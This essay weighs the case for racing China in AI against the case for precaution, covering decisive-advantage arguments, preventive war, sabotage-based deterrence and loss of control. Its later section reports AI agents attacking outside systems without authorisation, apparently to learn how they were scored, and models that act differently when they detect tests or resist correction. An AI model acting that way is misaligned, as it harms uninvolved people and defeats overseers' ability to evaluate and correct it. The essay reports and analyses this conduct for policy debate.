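# Whether Winning an AI Race Against a Rival State Should Come Before Precaution

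## The dispute and its terms

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and each government treats the other as its main competitor. Politicians, companies and researchers disagree about how this rivalry should affect safety rules. Some think a country should accept weaker rules if stronger ones would let its rival catch up. Others think the technology is dangerous enough that a country should put safety first, even if that weakens its position somewhat.

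Public statements of the two views came within a day of each other in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and he feared this could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control them. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and though the damage was small, Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him. The three men's companies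 build most of the models with which the United States is racing China (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026).

President Trump responded on 13 September, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that only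 China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). A dinner with Amodei two weeks later did not change his mind, according to Kitson's *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (2026).

Trump's reply conflates a claim about danger (the feared events will not happen) with a claim about priorities (staying ahead matters more than guarding against them). If he is right about the danger, there is nothing to trade off. The harder disagreement is with people who accept that some danger exists and still put the race first, such as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. He told interviewers that weekend that AI needs "some guardrails, some safety measures", but that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

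### Two positions, many degrees

A race-first strategy puts staying ahead of a rival state before safety rules when the two conflict. Precautionary governance means rules that require anyone building or releasing more capable AI to slow down or to show evidence of safety first, even while the danger is unproven.

The condition "when the two conflict" matters because someone who puts winning the race first can still support safety rules that don't slow development, and there may be plenty of those. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, put the combined effect of the concrete demands then being discussed at perhaps one or two percent. If that is roughly right, the two camps could agree on many safety measures before their priorities conflicted. However, the estimate is one blogger's calculation, and it did not cover a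 deliberate slowdown of the kind Amodei later proposed.

At the race-first extreme, a government accepts no rule that slows AI development at all. Trump came close to this in his posts of 14 September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Johnson's position is slightly less extreme. Amodei is somewhere in the middle, and he concedes more to the race than the headlines about him suggested. In an undated earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if American law slowed American companies "absolutely correct". He kept that premise in September. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the United States can slow down only as far as China will not catch up. He thinks a country can give up some of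 its lead for safety, and within that limit he wants binding rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 his company had already called for compulsory audits of the most capable models.

Amodei asks for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Altman's wording went further than Amodei's when he said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government in July to build the capacity for pacing through international coordination.

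The most precautionary position is that AI development should halt until someone shows that it is safe. Hardly anyone who holds it wants America to halt alone. The campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. The more relevant objection to this proposal is therefore that China would cheat, not that it would pull ahead. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a halt may have to be enforced, and has argued that the United States should run a risk of nuclear conflict rather than let unchecked AI training go on abroad.

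### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model of 2024 no longer qualifies in 2026, so lawmakers who regulate "frontier AI" have to keep updating the threshold. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). In American official papers after that date, the phrase can refer to an ordinary chatbot, but researchers who use it still mean AI that is far beyond any person.

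A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust during training until the model performs well. Most leading American companies keep the parameters of their best models secret and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published many of theirs. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it and users can remove its safeguards, so rules that bind only the developer become much less effective. Developers can also follow a leader more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

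Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and running the model for millions of users takes more. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI. The chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, which gives governments something to control. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, described access to advanced chips and the tools for making them as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it competes with the Chinese companies that would lose access. Still, the point helps explain why people who disagree about safety rules often agree about export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or remote computing to another country. If the controls work, they lengthen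 America's lead without weakening any safety rule at home, and a longer lead leaves more room to slow down.

### What "winning" can mean

A lead is how far one country's AI is ahead of another's, usually stated in months, computing power or test scores. The size of the lead can depend on the measure used. A country with ten times the computing power does not have models ten times as good, and it may be only months ahead. The lead's value depends on what the country is trying to win, which Trump's phrase does not specify.

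The most dramatic prize is reaching superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for pursuing it under the name "dominance doctrine". (Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, runs a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the summary is fair to the other side.) Believers in the doctrine argue, roughly, that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress will then depend on how good a country's existing AI is, so whoever is ahead will improve faster, and even a small gap will keep widening. The leader will turn its better AI into weapons: cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, swarms of drones, and missile defences strong enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Eventually it will be able to force every other AI programme to stop. It will then have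 a decisive advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

If this forecast is right, a safety rule that delays a country by three months could make it lose everything. But the argument assumes that the winner can control what it has built. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" accept most of the same forecast, including the speed, but expect loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot be stopped or corrected. In that case the country that finishes first gains nothing and loses as much as its rival. Whether this kind of winning gives the strongest reason to race or the strongest reason not to therefore depends on a technical question about control that has little to do with China.

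Military superiority is a more ordinary goal, and it does not require superintelligence. Armies have gained and lost technological advantages many times, and the rival usually adapts. Safety testing conflicts little with this goal, because commanders need drones that pick the right target. A country could also strictly regulate what companies release to the public while its army moves fast. But civilian and military AI cannot be fully separated. The same frontier model can help a business write software and help an attacker break into it, so a rule that slows training slows both uses. A military lead also provokes a response. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind, which removes some of the advantage.

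Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The News International that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, unlike Amodei, see the race as mainly economic. An economic race has no finishing line. A country that adopts AI a year late loses roughly a year of extra growth. That is a lot of money, but the country keeps its independence and can buy or copy much of what the leader invented. Adoption also depends on whether businesses trust the product, so some safety rules may pay for themselves. On this reading, a small lead is a weak reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe. However, many people who think in economic terms don't expect AI to cause a catastrophe either. Amadori and colleagues describe them as holding a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over a great deal of human work without overturning the international order. They therefore have less reason either to race or to stop.

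A country might also win by setting the world's standards. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI, because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Success in this sense depends on whose systems other countries build on and whose rules they copy. A somewhat weaker model that is free to download may spread further than the best one, especially in poorer countries. Precaution could even help, since a government that has given up its own safety rules has few for others to copy. But rules that keep American products off the market for long would leave the market to Chinese ones.

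The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is nearly true by definition if the prize is a decisive advantage over everyone else, but it is quite doubtful if the prize is economic growth.

### How the dispute developed

The language of a race is much older than the argument of September 2026, and both American parties have acted on it.

- July 2017: China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
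- October 2022: The Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a widely read case for a sprint to superintelligence a few months earlier.
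- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
- September 2026: Amodei called for pacing and Trump refused, with China's president, Xi Jinping, due at the White House later in the month. On 29 September, after a White House summit, technology executives signed an accord of their own alongside the renaming order, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

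Amodei returned to the subject in November with proposed principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### The claims in dispute

Values play a part in all this, since people differ over how much risk is tolerable and how bad a world under Chinese leadership would be. Most of the disagreement, though, turns on claims about facts, and the race-first case needs several of them to hold at once. A valuable lead is no argument against a safety rule that would not lose it, and a hostile rival matters less if its AI would do the same harm whoever came first. The precautionary case has its own dependencies: the danger has to be real, and slowing down has to reduce it rather than hand it to someone else. The main claims are these:

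1. A lead in AI, even a short one, would give a state lasting power or protect it from a rival's.
2. Frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, whichever country builds it, if development outruns safety work.
3. Racing leads each side to take more risk with safety than it would otherwise choose, and makes war more likely.
4. China's government is itself racing for AGI or superintelligence, and would use it to dominate others.
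5. China's AI would do its harm through deployment channels (the routes by which a state's AI comes into use, such as its army, its domestic economy, exported systems or open-weight models) that an American lead could block.
6. The American lead is small enough, and safety rules slow enough, for the rules to lose it.
7. Race-first policy has already weakened regulation and safety work in practice.
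8. One country, or its companies, can slow down without the rival's agreement and still keep enough of the lead.
9. The United States and China can agree to slow down together, with verification (the means by which each checks that the other is keeping the agreement) good enough for both to rely on.

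## The argument for putting the race first

Advocates of a race-first strategy rarely lay out their reasoning step by step. Their speeches and essays rest on five premises:

1. The first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage over all others, or at least a lasting one.
2. China's government would use that advantage worse than the American government would.
3. China is trying to get it, or soon will be.
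4. Safety rules cost enough speed to put the American lead at risk.
5. A country that loses the lead cannot regain it.

If all five are true, a safety rule that costs America its lead does lasting harm, and the country has a strong reason to refuse it. But the same rule might prevent something worse than coming second, such as a loss of control over AI that ruins both countries. The argument therefore holds only if the danger added by haste is smaller than the danger of losing, a comparison that most versions leave out.

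The conclusion weakens in different ways depending on which premise is false. If AI gives no lasting advantage, a lead in AI is like a lead in any other big industry, and the government can weigh the costs and benefits of each rule as it does for drugs or cars. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) take roughly this position in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. If an American monopoly would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, Americans may still want to win, but the rest of the world has no reason to help them. If China isn't racing, the United States can slow down and watch for signs that China has started. If safety rules barely slow development, even someone who puts the race first can accept them. And if a country can regain a lost lead, Congress can repeal a rule that turns out to slow development too much, and the United States can catch up.

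American officials have mostly asserted the premises without arguing for them. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, it treated AGI as something that one country acquires before another, like the atomic bomb. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the PRC is the People's Republic of China). Unlike the others, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth compared the risks of moving slowly with the risks of moving fast. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying, when he ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems, that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He may well be right about software that sorts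 intelligence reports, but the stakes are far higher with superintelligence.

### How a lead could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, has made the fullest case that the first country to superintelligence would dominate the rest. He published it in June 2024 as *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Once a country has AI that can do research, he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, to develop a century's worth of military technology in less than ten years.

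Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of a few decades does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce as large a mismatch. If AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of months might be enough, because the leader's systems would already be far beyond human ability while the follower's were still near human level.

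But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, so the comparison works only if AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to strike back. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network, which makes them hard to hack. A government would have to be very sure of these claims before acting on them, but nobody can test them beforehand.

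Turning a better model into a stronger country also takes more than research. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why people treat model capabilities as decisive while paying less attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. AI might design a new interceptor in an afternoon, but a country would still have to build thousands of them, and a lead of a few months could be over before the factories are ready. Aschenbrenner's best answer is hacking, which needs no factories. His dates are also open to question. Two months after his essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected that its forecast of AGI as soon as 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

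Mark Zuckerberg bases his version mostly on commercial competition rather than on a forecast about war. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he says that companies copy each other's innovations within months and that customers always want the most advanced model. He concludes that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that any policy that delays American releases by a month could put American leadership at risk. He also says that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger problem for national security than any specific issue AI will raise. But his reasons for valuing a two-month lead are mostly about market share, and he has a commercial interest because his company sells the product.

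### Whether a lost lead is lost for good

If companies copy innovations within months, a country that falls behind can presumably catch up the same way. Arbel and Tokson give an example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors could still tell from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those technologies depend on huge factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down.

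Self-improvement could break this pattern by widening the gap faster than copying can close it. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could produce a durable lead, but they doubt it will, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would limit the pace. They wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September. That acceleration makes a runaway lead more plausible, but the gap need not grow if all the leading companies speed up together.

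If chips limit AI progress, the country with the most chips has the advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's edge over China in computing power, about nine to one, matters more than the gap of a few months between their models. A country with that much hardware could fall behind in models for a while and still have a good chance of recovering.

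Aschenbrenner was more worried about theft. He thought security at the American companies was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms or the finished models and catch up at once. He most urgently wanted the companies to lock down their systems. Better security has little to do with safety rules, and a government could pursue it without repealing any.

### Who would hold the power

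The comparison between governments is one of the stronger parts of the case. Dictators have always depended on other people to read the mail, make the arrests and fire on the crowd, and those people can refuse or join a coup. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that powerful AI may remove this dependence. It cites the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner imagines one leader eventually commanding millions of robot police, with lie detection good enough to find every dissenter. Such a dictatorship might be the first that is not vulnerable to revolt.

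Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can experiment and correct its errors. His case therefore doesn't rest on America having better values, and it should appeal even to people who think American policy is often wrong. He also cites how the Chinese Communist Party has used the powers it already has, including to detain about a million Uyghurs and suppress Hong Kong.

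But an obedient robot army would work just as well for an American president. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "internal dictators". American democracy also relies on human cooperation, and AI could replace the officials who would resign and the soldiers who would refuse unlawful orders. Amadori and colleagues say it is unclear whether a state that won the race could stay stable at home. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone holding such power would struggle to resist using it, and he puts his hope in "the wisdom of the Framers".

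Nobody can measure the risk of a permanent dictatorship precisely, but the same AI seems more likely to produce one in China than in the United States, which has competitive elections, independent courts and a free press. China has none of these. How much more likely depends on whether American institutions would still limit the government's power once a single office controlled the AI. Someone who finds the argument about values convincing should therefore want both an American lead and legal limits on who controls the most powerful systems.

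An American lead would also do little for people inside China. Automated repression needs good AI but not the best, so the Party could watch its citizens with models a year behind the frontier. To protect them, the United States would have to use its power to change how China is governed, and advocates of a lead disagree about whether it should. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted democracies to be strong enough to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries as well.

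Amodei tentatively proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy goes against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics.

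### A lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner argues that a country needs a lead in the race so that it has time for safety work. At some point while AI is improving itself, developers may have to stop for six months to make sure they can still control it, or move much of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. A country that is two years ahead can do this and still finish first, but one that is two months ahead can't, and Aschenbrenner expects it to rush through the most dangerous period without stopping. He therefore wants a lead large enough that the country can give up part of it when safety requires.

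This is partly an argument about timing. A month of caution does more good when researchers have something useful to study. Amodei said in September 2026 that the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways that mattered. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. Zuckerberg concedes a little of this, writing that taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions where American companies are more than a few months ahead.

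The lead would also help in negotiations. Aschenbrenner expects any treaty signed during a close race to collapse, since a few months of secret work could be enough to win. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of weapons and little to gain by cheating. He would wait until America was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. Anthropic holds a similar view. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects a close race to push companies into skipping tests and make governments reluctant to regulate.

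Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to favour slowing down eventually. A lead that nobody ever spends buys no safety.

### Whether the leader would spend it

Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 came close to testing the idea of building a lead first and then using it for safety. Aschenbrenner's argument could justify the refusal, because Anthropic had estimated in May that the lead was at least several months, which may be well short of the two years he had in mind. But a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to slow down for safety, however large the lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner simply assumed the United States would care about a safety regime once it was ahead.

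Some evidence supports the other side. Amodei noted in November that the White House accord had encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, and that the government had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither step need take much time. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But he is describing his own company as its chief executive, and the United States can more easily accept one American company losing ground to another than the country losing ground to China.

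Even a government that took the danger seriously would find it hard to use its lead to take precautions. It would have wanted the lead because a few months might decide everything, and now it would have to give up six months deliberately. It also wouldn't know exactly how large its lead was. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and the rival might have a secret programme or a stolen model. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. A government could try to bind itself by announcing in advance how large a lead is enough, but Trump has not named a figure.

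### Whether the rival would sit still

Aschenbrenner's offer would reach China just as its leaders realised that they were about to lose for good. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, with each side tempted to disable the other's data centres before the gap becomes permanent, and he hopes that China would prefer a generous deal to a desperate gamble. But China would have to believe the promise of noninterference, and nobody could force the winner to keep it. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" would do little to reassure Beijing, because the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

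States have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining decisive power, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why China might not do so. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop an American programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could bring nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of war would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions but would plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

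His historical precedent is weaker than he suggests. He writes that America led on nuclear weapons, used its lead to build the nonproliferation regime, and that no other path has worked. Yet from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the bomb, it failed to get the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both countries had thousands of warheads and a common interest in keeping such weapons from everyone else. American power may well have helped restrain smaller countries, but it did not persuade its main rival, the Soviet Union, to stop.

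## The argument for putting precaution first

Advocates of precaution can distrust China and believe its victory would be terrible, yet still think that racing is a bad way to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for a country that races: its rival may overtake it anyway, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI they build. Whether precaution should come first depends on how large these dangers are and how much racing adds to each, since some of the danger would exist at any speed.

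### Being overtaken anyway

A government that drops safety rules to go faster takes on the extra danger immediately and gets only a better chance of winning in return. That chance may not improve much, because a rival that steals the country's AI technology may speed up too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, share Aschenbrenner's worry about theft. They put the AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where a company at level five can keep out the spies of a well-resourced state. They doubt that any quick fix could raise the companies to level four or five within months.

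They also question whether a narrow lead is worth much. A country may gain power over its rival only by being far ahead, at capability level 30, say, when the rival is at level 15. Advocates of racing tend to assume instead that whoever reaches one particular level gains power over everyone below it. If a large gap is needed, finishing a few months early would gain little, and the leader would have to keep racing for years. AI that rapidly improves itself could open up a gap that large, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid progress, in which case no country has the advantage.

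All this makes racing less valuable, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be better. A country that slows down is easier to overtake, so the case for precaution also depends on the other two dangers.

### How a race could start a war

A preventive attack is one that a state makes to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. AI could make such attacks more tempting because the balance of power might shift within weeks or months, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*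 (2025). The nuclear powers, by contrast, had years to work out how to live with each other's weapons.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash examine what would make states give in to this temptation. In another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, which would make the winner of the race the more likely attacker. If America won, its president might face the hardest decision when a Chinese project was a few months from catching up.

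Faster weapons also leave people less time to decide. Brundage compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes. In a "flash war", automated systems would react to each other and do serious damage before any leader understood what was happening, and a hotline might be too slow to help. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country losing ground might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system automated part of that decision. Several countries have recently given assurances against this, but it is unclear whether every nuclear power would respect them. Safety rules for companies would not keep AI out of weapons, though a slower pace would give armies more time to test what they buy.

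Finally, war is more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. Since nobody can count AI capabilities, both governments might enter a crisis expecting to win. One might not know that a cyberattack had already compromised its weapons.

Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, thinks moving quickly could be safer. In her view, a long period in which every army expects powerful AI but none plans for it openly would lead to these misjudgements. But she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and let others track their computing power, which is closer to an agreement than a race.

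### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

The risk of preventive war and the value of a lead both depend heavily on whether AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. In her introduction to an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, Luisa Rodriguez writes that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence may be the most important question in geopolitics.

In the Perry World House volume, James Fearon explains why he expects countermeasures to preserve that ability. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and America's thousands of warheads have not made it give up its own. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in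 which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more.

To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or stop nearly every one in flight. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success. Meanwhile, the enemy could add decoys or find ways to deliver weapons without missiles.

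If Fearon is right, coming second would be much less dangerous than Aschenbrenner fears, which would weaken the case for racing. It would also weaken part of the case for precaution, because a rival that still trusts its deterrent has less reason to attack. Fearon grants that states might compete dangerously to restore a deterrent that AI had only partly weakened. He is more worried that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing. He has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument doesn't address loss of control.

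### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of attack could restrain AI development. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. When a state sees a rival making a bid for dominance, it threatens to disable the project. It could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Every state knows that its own bid would meet the same response, so none makes one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and burying one would add years of construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

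The scheme can begin without a treaty, but both sides would have to maintain it. Under the proposal, each side should make clear which actions would provoke which response, build its data centres far from cities, and let others see enough of them to avoid false alarms. Neither side should try to make its projects invulnerable. The proposal is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to attack by the other.

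If countries could successfully attack whichever rival was closest to winning the race, the most dangerous projects would slow down even if no government passed a safety rule. The attacks would also take away the prize that race-first advocates hope for.

But the threat has to be credible, and Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk of war suggests that its most violent forms may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues, who have their own doubts about preventive war between nuclear powers, cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to the scheme, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). It is also unclear when a state should carry out its threat, because training a dangerous model can look much like training a commercial one. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a more constructive approach and tried to identify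 the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the scheme would probably be temporary. Sabotage that stops a data centre can't stop progress in algorithms and chips, which will eventually let developers manage without the largest data centres. And if companies learn to keep out spies and hackers, missiles will be the only threat left. A government that was wrong about what its rival was training could then start a nuclear crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the idea deserves study, because a race could also escalate and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

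Other researchers would rather not rely on threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter of RAND's AGI initiative, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for the shocks on the way to AGI and for a rival's AI-enabled weapons, instead of racing or restricting the pace.

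### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the one danger with no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train a model by rewarding it for results, so they can see what it does but mostly not why. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently then, so good test results are less reassuring. Having more resources and avoiding shutdown also make almost any goal easier to reach, so a capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction even if it had no hostility towards people.

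Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar concluded in a review the same year that it was hard to be extremely confident either way.

Two incidents in July 2026 added to the evidence for precaution. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring their work. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In the second, an Anthropic model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing attacked a real software project outside the test. The institute said that no harm resulted, and it later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's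 incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

These incidents make it hard to argue that leading developers reliably control their systems. The models could apparently recognise the rules or the harm but went ahead anyway, and their actions reached people who had no part in the tests. But neither case came close to a catastrophe. The agents were pursuing assigned tasks, and nothing in METR's finding suggests that they sought power for its own sake. People also regained control and could study what had happened. The British test allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, and newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the same scenario. There is also little sign that competition with China caused either incident.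 A race-first advocate could fairly attribute the incidents to faults that developers are learning to fix, though a more capable model might hide the same faults better.

Smaller failures matter for the race even if they never grow into larger ones. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. A country's net gain from AI would then be its benefits minus the harm from accidents and misuse, and a country that went faster might gain less.

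Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how haste raises the danger. In the model, a developer is safe as long as the capability it has reached stays below the highest level it can handle safely. Safety research raises that limit, and testing shows how close the developer is to it. But testing only helps a developer that can stop, and a country in an all-out race may not be able to. Haste also leaves less time for research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

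The loss would be smaller if AI systems did most of the safety research, since better models would then speed up both kinds of work, but a country in a race has a strong incentive to put that extra labour into capabilities. Technical research would also solve only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and control over AI systems would directly prevent only one of them, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions until society breaks down, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines because everyone else is doing it. Governments need laws and agreements to prevent these, and those take time however good the models are.

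### The Manhattan Trap

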